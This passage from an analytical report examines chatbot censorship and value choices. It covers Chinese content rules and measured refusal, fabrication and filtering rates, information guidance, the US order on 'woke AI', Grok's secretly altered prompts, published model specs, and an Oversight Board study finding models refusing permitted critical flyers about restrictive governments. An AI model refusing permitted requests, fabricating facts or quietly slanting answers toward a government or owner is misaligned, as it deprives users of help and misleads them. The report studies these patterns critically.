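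Regulators enforce the rules. In July 2023 they reportedly ordered two websites to shut down for offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign called "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology". According to its public report, which Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. The report is direct official evidence that the state got companies to change both training data and filters, though the CAC has an interest in making its campaign look successful.

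The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect in the summer of 2026, may add to the pressure. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) write in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that it makes anyone who undermines ethnic unity liable, including, at least on paper, foreigners outside China. Although the law is not about chatbots, a developer would be unwise to ignore it when training a model to discuss Tibet or the Uyghurs, the two subjects on which Lim and Röttger found Chinese and American models furthest apart.

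### How often Chinese models refuse or mislead

Pan and Xu tried to measure what this regime does to answers. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, taking the topics from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They then held 100 conversations with each of nine models, going through the whole list in a new random order each time. (They got fewer conversations out of Baidu's Ernie Bot.) When they asked in Chinese, the models refused this often:

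| Model | Year tested | Developer's country | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | 2023 | United States | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, GPT-4 | 2023 | United States | between 0 and 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | United States | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | United States | 0% |

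Each conversation contained all 145 questions, so earlier refusals may have made later ones more likely. Someone who asks a single question might get an answer more often than in these conversations. But this effect is far too small to explain the gap between Chinese and American models, since every model was given the same list.

The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals. Some were simply false. The researchers called an answer completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. They found three kinds:

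- **Refutation**, where the model disputes the question. One Chinese model answered a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng by stating that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone should safeguard national security.
- **Avoidance**, where it leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and explained that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".
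- **Fabrication**, where it makes something up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

The fabricated biography of Liu may result from a lack of training data about him rather than direct censorship, since language models often present made-up details as fact when they have little data on a subject. The answer about Wei looks more deliberate because it includes an official position that nobody had asked for.

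The figures for false answers are less convincing than those for refusals. DeepSeek's rate was about 22 percent, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM scored 8.3 percent, within the 6 to 10 percent range of the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan also had fewer chances to be wrong because it refused so many questions. If its 8.3 percent is a share of all responses, then about 21 percent of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate. The scoring method matched human judgments only 83 percent of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

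### Why the refusals point to the developers

Censored training text does not seem to be the main reason Chinese models refuse more often than non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Chinese censors do not control most English text, so if censored text were the cause, Chinese models would refuse much less in English. American models, which were also trained on a lot of Chinese text, would refuse often in Chinese. Neither happened. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

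Something that works in both languages must therefore account for most of the gap. The obvious candidates are post-training and filters, both of which the developer controls. The wording of the refusals supports this explanation. ChatGLM's response was an apology that "as an AI assistant" it could only provide objective information, and a model is unlikely to have learned that sentence from a censored newspaper. This does not contradict the finding by Waight and colleagues that training text makes models more favourable to a government in its own language, because they measured the slant of answers and a refusal has almost no content that could be slanted.

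Chinese models could also refuse more because their technology is weaker or their customers are different, but then they should refuse more on harmless subjects too. Pan and Xu picked out 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that Baidu's censored search engine lets people look up, and found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was considerably smaller on these questions.

The version of ChatGLM tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused much less often than the three later Chinese models. The Measures may explain the difference, but this is only one model, and ChatGLM began as an academic project, which could equally explain why it was more open.

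Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship, because they compared existing models and did not follow one company before and after a rule changed. Training data and engineering choices may explain part of the gap. For the refusals, at least, deliberate compliance seems the most likely main cause, because the law demands it and regulators check for it.

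### Blocking at the question, the search and the answer

Pan and Xu used the interfaces that companies offer to programmers, so they could not always tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) observed the filters by intercepting the traffic between their own browser and five Chinese chatbot websites. This traffic contained details that the screen did not show, including error codes for blocked questions and answers.

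In March 2025 they asked each website 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 counting each language separately. They repeated every question five times, each time in a new chat.

| Service (company) | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 | The answer (79% of blocks) |
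| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | The answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 | The answer (62%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | The question (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | The question (89%) |

One kind of filter checks the user's question before the model writes anything. In both forms of Chinese, four of the five services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage. They also blocked a question asking what "May 35th" means, a term people use for 4 June to get past censors. The filters on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all five runs.

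The next stage at which a chatbot can block a response is the web search. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes retrieved a list of pages and then stopped before writing an answer. Kimi did this most often, in almost a third of the responses it blocked. By then the links had already reached the user's computer, but they did not appear on the screen.

The last filter checks the answer while the model is writing it. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model correctly answered Xi Jinping, but the company's filter then replaced the answer on the website with a content security warning. This blocking is erratic because the model words its answer differently each time. Of 349 questions that a service blocked at this stage at least once (counting services separately), only 29 were blocked at this stage in all five runs.

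The prompt language again made little difference for most services. DeepSeek blocked 28 questions in English and 30 in Simplified Chinese. The company mattered much more, as Baidu blocked 13 times as many questions as ByteDance's Doubao under the same law. The count includes only questions blocked by filters, so Doubao may also have avoided others through refusals learned in training.

People outside China get the same filters. Ablove and colleagues repeated parts of their test in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found no difference in how the services blocked questions. A separate study, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, tested three Chinese chatbots with questions in Simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three kept strictly to Beijing's official line.

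### What remains when a foreign company runs the model

Ablove and colleagues note that the open-weight versions of these models contain none of the three filters. A foreign company that runs an open-weight version on its own servers therefore gets only the refusals and slants the model learned in training.

In early 2025 those learned refusals were much less reliable than the filters. DeepSeek's model sometimes declined to explain what happened during the Great Leap Forward, for example, but such refusals occurred in only three out of five runs on average. Qwen described the dismissal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a "normal cadre rotation" in one run and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair in the other four. Ablove and colleagues conclude that training alone could not satisfy the law, which would explain why the companies added filters.

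Training may now account for more of the censorship. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports a test of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B by a company called Interpretic AI. Interpretic reused Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese and judged that the model censored its answers to 98 of 113 sensitive ones. After the company edited the model's parameters, the number fell to four. The edit could not have had that effect if the restrictions had been in a separate filter.

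The figure of 98 cannot be compared with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because an answer can count as censored without being a refusal. Interpretic used another language model, which it does not name, to judge the answers, and the company had an uncensored version of Qwen to promote. Nobody else had replicated the test by the start of November.

A model can also keep the restrictions it has learned after a new owner trains it further. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, found Chinese political positions in the output of some models that Japanese companies had retrained.

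Running a Chinese model outside its developer's own service does not always make its answers freer. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi-K2-Thinking the same questions on Moonshot's international website and in a downloadable version without web access. The downloadable version stayed close to the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website gave balanced answers on some of these subjects because it drew on foreign sources such as Human Rights Watch, but on others it started an answer and then cut it off. A foreign company that runs the downloadable version avoids Moonshot's filter but also loses the web search that made some answers more balanced. Unless the company adds its own search engine, its users may get more of the official view than Moonshot's users do.

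### Information guidance

A refusal at least lets the user know that something is missing. But under its policy of information guidance (*yulun daoxiang*), the Communist Party steers public opinion by choosing what people are told as well as what is kept from them. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) lists some of the usual methods in the press, such as ordering outlets to stress a preferred account or drowning out unwanted facts with other material.

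A chatbot can do the same by answering at length. The CAC seems to want this, at least within China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, which Pan and Xu quote, the CAC's auditors concentrated on "ensuring high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. A model that refused all such questions would be safe, but curious users would look for answers elsewhere.

Colville and colleagues distinguish two forms of guidance. In what they call hard propaganda, the model repeats official language or uses it to refuse a question. In soft propaganda, the model plays down criticism and gives more room to positive messages. They found that Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages and at first seemed almost free of control, but it followed the party line on human rights in Tibet. The newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered.

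Their best example of soft guidance came from a harmless request, which asked Kimi's international website to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. All six times they tried it, the first suggestion was a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two universities, one of which has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on messaging for foreigners. The same request about Tibetan or Taiwanese culture produced several international organisations. A student who took the advice would have no reason to suspect any guidance. The pattern is suggestive, but nobody has shown that Moonshot put the tour there on purpose, and it could simply have ranked high in the search results.

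CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026) reports researchers' finding that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Qwen also appeared to have no information about Tiananmen Square and to reject mentions of Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear to whom critics compare Xi. CBS reports that Qwen has been downloaded over 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber are among the firms that use it.

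The Hong Kong finding is an example of guidance more than refusal, because a reader who did not already know about the police violence would be misled. CBS also describes Qwen as "programmed for censorship", which is plausible given the filing rules, though the answers alone do not prove it.

In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, measuring both guidance and refusal. Only 17 to 41 percent of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, the models refused, or they repeated official doctrine or changed the subject, which a count of refusals alone would miss.

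Some Chinese models, however, readily criticise the government, as Ozerov (2026) found in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* after asking hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages. When he asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Its developer, Zhipu, has received investment from Chinese state bodies, so state funding evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow the government's line.

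Ozerov also defines a pro-China lean rather broadly, counting any answer that agrees with an official position, even if the answer is true.

### Is foreign opinion the target?

Chinese officials' interest in using chatbots for propaganda abroad is part of a longer effort. In 2013 Xi described a "public opinion struggle" with the West, and the party has since enlisted state media, universities and private technology companies to improve China's image abroad. In December 2024 a professor of journalism at Fudan University argued in a journal under the party's Propaganda Department that generative AI could offer an alternative to "Western-centrism" by tailoring answers to different foreign audiences. Colville and colleagues, who report this, also quote the chairman of the AI company iFLYTEK, who predicted that China's influence "will quickly increase" if it helps more countries build large models.

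Government bodies promote Chinese models abroad, and most of those models have been through the CAC's filing process or are adapted from models that have. Officials therefore know that models built to satisfy Chinese censors are going to other countries. State-owned firms also hold significant stakes in important subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, which gives the state ways to make requests that no law mentions.

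Alternatively, the companies may mainly be obeying Chinese law and exporting the same models to save money, which would make the effects abroad incidental. Using the same filters in Singapore as in China is also the cheapest option. This filtering is poor propaganda, because someone in Seoul who watches an answer about Xi vanish from the screen will probably think less of China and may go back to an American chatbot.

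The answers on Kimi's international website are evidence against a state campaign to persuade foreigners. Moonshot wants paying customers overseas, and on several subjects the site gave them Human Rights Watch's account of events. The website would have been the easiest place for the state to persuade those users, because Moonshot can change the site's answers at any time.

The evidence is mixed on whether the guidance is also meant for foreign readers. Colville and colleagues found that some Qwen models give guided answers in English that they do not give in other languages. Qwen3, for example, aggressively defended China's conduct in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited Amnesty International's criticisms in Thai and Hindi. Colville and colleagues take such English answers as a sign that guidance is not just for Chinese readers. But Beijing is working hard to win influence in Southeast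 Asia, so a deliberate campaign would be unlikely to neglect Thai. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3's post-training was less thorough in Thai and Hindi than in English. This would fit an analysis by the research project SpeechMap, cited in the anoni.net article, which found that Qwen3's censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English and patchy in Finnish.

China's domestic law is probably the main reason its chatbots refuse or evade questions, including those from foreigners. So far nobody has found an order telling a company what its chatbot should say to people abroad.

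A useful test would be to ask the domestic and international versions of a single chatbot the same questions, in the same language and the same week. Chinese law gives a company no reason to make the international version more favourable to Beijing than the domestic one, so if it were, the company or the state would need to explain why.

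## Deliberate choices of values by developers and governments elsewhere

China has the strictest government rules on what chatbots say, but other governments and every large developer also choose values for their models. Probably no assistant can be free of values, and governments and developers often use this point to defend their choices, but it doesn't settle which choices are acceptable.

### Why a chatbot cannot be free of values

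The argument runs as follows:

1. A chatbot has to do something with every question. It can answer, set out several views or refuse, and each of these suits somebody. Refusing to write a protest flyer, for instance, suits the official whom the flyer would have criticised.
2. Facts alone do not determine the answer to a political question. Anyone who writes a paragraph about Crimea has to choose between "annexation" and "reunification", and decide how much room to give a view that most governments reject.
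3. The developer cannot avoid these choices. If it tells raters which answers to prefer, it makes them directly. If it does nothing, the model falls back on the balance of its training text, which in some countries a censor has shaped.
4. A chatbot's answers will therefore favour some values over others, whatever its developer does.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which holds only for some of the questions people ask. Whether Russian troops were in Crimea in March 2014 is a question of fact, and a chatbot that denies they were there is wrong, whatever its values. The argument applies to wording, emphasis and moral judgement, but it does not justify a false biography of a dissident.

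It also doesn't follow that all slants are equally bad. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept that AI can't be completely neutral, but they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. A developer can still get closer to it by, for example, having the chatbot refuse to answer, present a range of reasonable views or state its bias openly. Each method has drawbacks. A chatbot that refuses is less useful, and one that always presents two sides can make a baseless claim look respectable.

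### What makes a choice objectionable

An elected parliament may have a better claim than a company's unelected managers to choose a chatbot's values for its own voters, but it doesn't answer to users in other countries. A user in Kenya, for example, can't vote out the American Congress. Governments can also punish companies that disobey, which makes a government's preferences harder to escape than a company's.

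Disclosure matters because people can allow for a leaning they know about. A published document helps only if it describes the rules the chatbot actually follows and users have some way of learning what it says, since hardly anyone reads a long specification before asking about a war.

Users should also be able to contest or change the choice. A default that a user can switch off with a sentence ("give me the strongest case for the other side") does much less harm than a rule no user can override. Users who can't change a rule may still be able to complain to someone who can correct it, or move to a rival chatbot.

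The last criterion, whose interests the choice serves, is the hardest to apply. Most rules fall somewhere between a ban on explaining how to make nerve gas, which serves almost everyone, and a ban on criticising the chatbot's owner, which serves the owner. Censors also usually say they are protecting the public. One rough check is whether the people who made the rule would accept it if it protected a rival.

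These criteria don't add up to a score, because a rule can meet one and fail another. For example, a government can be entirely open about a rule that serves only itself, and a company can keep a harmless rule secret.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order directing US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

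The order handles disclosure fairly well. It bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and a vendor can meet that requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. In principle, a company could therefore sell the government a model with an ideological slant if it disclosed the slant.

The order is less convincing as a statement of neutrality, because the only ideology it names is one the president's opponents favour. Its definition of DEI also combines the suppression of facts about race or sex, which would be inaccurate whatever one's politics, with the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars and the two main parties dispute. The order gives a fair example of the first, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But a chatbot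 that explained a wage gap by systemic racism could also violate the order, and it is not obvious that one that dismissed the idea would. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes Trump's view as the inverse of President Biden's, since Biden's order had warned that AI could worsen discrimination.

Later documents use milder wording and add procedures. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was trained or tested, guidance for users and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias and any training done abroad.

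Agencies have the option of asking whether the company changed the model to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". To answer honestly, Alibaba would have to mention China's content rules. Because of the exception, the list has no matching question about changes made to please the U.S. government, which a buyer in France or India would want to know about.

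The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the American government, then drafted a standard contract clause. Its March 2026 draft would have allowed only "American AI Systems". The June draft instead asked contractors to "maximize" their use of models under American control, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That draft kept the two principles, dropped the reference to DEI and required the government to give contractors written notice and time to fix a problem before ending a contract. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of it, including the principles. The final clause took effect on 19 October and overrides any conflicting contractor terms, according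 to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A day later, the Pentagon told its buyers that following the White House's directives is mandatory and gave them model contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

All of this applies to government purchases, and the order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what private customers buy. People abroad would feel the effect only if companies changed the models they sell to everyone, which they might do to avoid the cost of a separate government version. Trump seemed to want that. At the signing, he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" and said other countries did not want "woke" models either, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). It is unclear whether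 any company has changed its public chatbot because of the order.

A second measure would reach the public directly. In July 2026 the FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy under which a company could be deceiving its customers if it distorts its model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, another law firm's summary, says the FTC assumes customers expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. Targeting secrecy is sensible, but the commission would also decide which aims count as ideological, and its announcement has already put Colorado's AI law in that category. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that all but one of the FTC's examples of such distortion are hypothetical.

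The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, linked the policy to Trump's goal of American "global dominance in artificial intelligence". Selling the most chatbots is a different aim from changing what foreigners believe, though achieving it would make changing their beliefs easier.

### Grok's changed instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok provides a real example of secret steering. It also answers questions on X, Elon Musk's social network, and in 2025 its instructions caused at least three scandals.

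In February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and said the company had reversed it.

In May, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI admitted that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policies. xAI didn't name the person who made the change. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers 24 hours a day.

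In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and said that a software update had fed Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours, and that the underlying model was not the cause. One instruction told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was replying to, which xAI said led it to copy extremists. A few days later, xAI explained why its new model, Grok 4, looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The company said nobody had instructed the model to do this, and that it had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and searched for what its maker thought. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

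The February change fails all the criteria. An employee acting alone made it in secret, users could not switch it off, and it protected the company's owner and his political ally. The May change was just as secret, and it also concerned foreign policy. Two days earlier, the first white South Africans whom the Trump administration accepted as refugees had landed in the United States. Musk was working for the administration at the time. But nobody has shown that he or any official asked for the change, so it is not an established case of state influence.

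The July episode is different because xAI had openly decided to make Grok less cautious. In its published prompt, xAI had already told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. A company may choose that style, and users who dislike it can use another chatbot. The trouble came from outdated instructions that xAI says it didn't mean to use. Publishing a prompt therefore has limited value unless outsiders can check that the company is using it.

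### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI sets out its choices in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the document around five values: models should serve what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. OpenAI sets the Spec's boundaries. Businesses that build on the model can direct it within those boundaries, and users can direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the business (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

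How much a user can change depends on the level of the rule. Only OpenAI's Model Spec can contain "root-level" rules, which nobody can override. Users can override user-level principles by saying so. Guidelines are weaker, and the context of a conversation can be enough to set them aside. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

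OpenAI doesn't want its models to act on their own idea of what benefits humanity. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey on that basis, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Spec adds that a model undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda".

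This restraint is itself a value, because it puts individual choice first. Someone who thinks a good adviser should uphold religious duty or social harmony would not call it neutral. It is still easier to defend than most alternatives, because a user who wants religious advice can ask for it.

Two changes in the new Spec could matter more outside the United States. Newsroom America mentions a new default that models should follow relevant social norms, and Mowshowitz reports that the root-level rules now put more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". The emphasis on laws is unremarkable in most countries, but in Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime, it might give a model a reason to refuse criticism of him that would be legal in Australia. Whether it does depends largely on which country's laws OpenAI considers applicable when the user and the target of the criticism are in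 different countries.

Anthropic's equivalent, published in January 2026, is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists mainly of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. On politics, the constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Businesses can change some of these defaults, for example to build a tool for practising debates. The constitution also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

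In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether Claude was politically even-handed. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair differed only in their politics, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A grading model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing, and also counted refusals and mentions of opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4.

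Anthropic used Claude to grade the test, which is an obvious weakness, although two rivals scored slightly higher than Claude and Anthropic released the test for others to run. The larger limitation is that the test covers only American politics, as Anthropic acknowledged, so a model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still favour one foreign government over another.

### Even-handed at home, uneven abroad

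The same version of Claude Sonnet did much worse in the Oversight Board's July 2026 study, which looked at how models treat foreign governments. Models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of those about other countries, although the board sent the requests from Australia.

The board classed a country as restrictive if it has laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforces them. It compared five such countries (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It picked four targets in each country: a named leader, an office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It wrote seven requests in English and sent each one five times per target to ten models in March 2026. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest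 flyer and a satirical limerick), and the others asked for yes-or-no opinions or for material about violence.

After some technical failures, the board had 13,524 responses. Software labeled each one as a refusal or as compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97 percent of the time on a separate sample. A flyer that was neutral or praised its target counted as a refusal. The board switched off the extra safety filters of the two cloud services it used, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

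The averages conceal very different models. The board gives figures for critical material from eight of the ten:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
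| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Three of these models show almost no gap, so the technology doesn't make one inevitable. Where a model comes from doesn't explain the gap either, since DeepSeek's models behaved much like Google's and Meta's larger ones.

The board could not determine the cause, but it suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of the differences and that post-training probably explains the more consistent ones. In its results, Google's two models behaved quite differently, which would be odd if Google had a firm policy of sparing repressive governments. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive countries. Taiwan protects free speech, so its laws can't explain the refusals. Perhaps the model had learned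 to be careful with any subject that often appears alongside warnings about political risk, which would include both Taiwan and Xi Jinping.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the sample has only ten countries. In the board's statistical model, the odds of refusal are about three to 27 times as high for a restrictive country.

If nobody chose this pattern, asking who chose it and why won't explain it, and a developer can't disclose a pattern it hasn't noticed. A Thai exile in Brisbane who wants a flyer about the king still gets less help than a British republican does. The legal scholar Clay Calvert makes a related point in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), contrasting the FTC's speculative worry about scheming companies with the problem the board measured.

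### Models that governments sponsor

Some governments have responded to foreign chatbots by building or sponsoring their own models, called sovereign models, to avoid depending on foreign ones. This makes the choice of values a national matter, and some countries make that choice much more openly than others.

Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is the most open of these models. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and published the weights, the training code and the means of reconstructing the training data. The developers also wrote a "Swiss AI Charter", which draws on Swiss traditions such as consensus-building, and used it in post-training to score answers on contested subjects. The values are national, but anyone can read the charter, see how the developers applied it and retrain the model to follow a different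 one.

Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and promoted it as fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage. Many Arabic speakers may well want that, since American models learn mostly from English text. But "Islamic values" is a broad label, and users can't tell from it what the chatbot will say about the crown prince, in a country that imprisons people who criticise him. Buyl and colleagues found that other, earlier models from the Gulf gave lower ratings to people associated with human rights and minorities, which is a reason to test what such a label covers.

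Russia justifies developing its own AI models by objecting to Western ones. At a conference in November 2023, Vladimir Putin accused Western models of ignoring or "cancelling" Russian culture and called their dominance in Russia unacceptable. The best-known Russian alternative is GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. When a user raises a sensitive political subject, GigaChat often replies with a stock message that language models have no opinions and that it may limit such conversations. The message makes a restriction look like neutrality and omits who decided which subjects are sensitive.

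All three projects are mainly for domestic users. By the definition used here, they would become instruments of influence abroad only if foreigners relied on them and the state intended to sway those users. They are still relevant as examples of what a world of openly national chatbots would look like.

### One standard or many

The case for having many models with known loyalties starts from people's disagreement about how to live, which no company in California can settle for everyone. A handful of models now answer questions for more than a billion people, so a single developer's habits can spread widely. With many models whose loyalties were known, readers could compare them as they compare newspapers. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity", meaning that the collection as a whole does not lean one way, though each model may.

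That works only if people use more than one model, and most have little reason to. A national model may also reflect the government's views and leave out those of the country's minorities, in which case a foreign chatbot would serve them better.

Pluralism can instead exist inside a single model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or give answers in the same proportions as a given population would. Asked whether a country should abolish its monarchy, the first model would set out both cases, the second would argue as a republican on request, and the third would answer in favour of abolition 30 percent of the time if 30 percent of the public supported it. The first requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable.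 The second gives users the most control, but they have to know that other perspectives exist before they can ask for them.

The alternative is a common standard of even-handedness for all models. Outsiders can test it without agreeing on politics by changing only the country or leader in a request, as *Geopolitical alignment* did with policies and the Oversight Board did with flyers. A common standard would also keep chatbots in two neighbouring countries from giving incompatible accounts of the same border war.

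Critics object that "neutral" often means whatever the developer's own culture takes for granted, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Even Chinese models gave answers to surveys of moral values that looked more American than Chinese. Anthropic measured even-handedness between American parties, and the White House defined ideology in terms of American political disputes. In the Oversight Board's test, Llama 4 Maverick described support for the American government as a "civic duty", and it never recommended supporting a restrictive government, usually because of human rights. A Chinese official would call that a Western bias. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, was favourable to China's leaders and institutions in all 60 cases where it answered.

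The objection is weaker against a test of consistency than against a list of approved opinions. Such a test requires a model only to treat similar cases the same way, not to approve or disapprove of any government. But someone still has to judge which cases are similar, and therefore whether a difference in treatment reflects a difference in conduct. An honest model should, for example, describe a government that jails its critics differently from one that doesn't.

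That judgement is not very hard for many requests. A flyer against King Charles and one against the king of Thailand are the same kind of document. A developer could reasonably have its model warn a user in Bangkok that the Thai flyer might lead to prison. Refusing to write it for someone in Brisbane would be much harder to justify, and a developer that wanted its model to refuse anyway could at least publish the rule.

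## How a country's models reach people abroad

A slanted model influences people abroad only if they use it. They may use a chatbot run by a company in another country, or a local product built on a foreign open-weight model. Governments can also bring foreign models into a country through joint laboratories or export deals. American chatbots get most of the direct visits, but developers increasingly build their own products on Chinese models.

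### Visiting a foreign company's chatbot

This route would best suit a state seeking influence abroad, because the company keeps full control of the answers. The United States is far ahead of China on this route.

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) estimated visits from 135 countries to the websites of American and Chinese chatbots. Monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when American sites received about 93 percent of them. Chinese sites received about 570 million visits that month, even though their traffic had at one point grown by 460 percent in two months.

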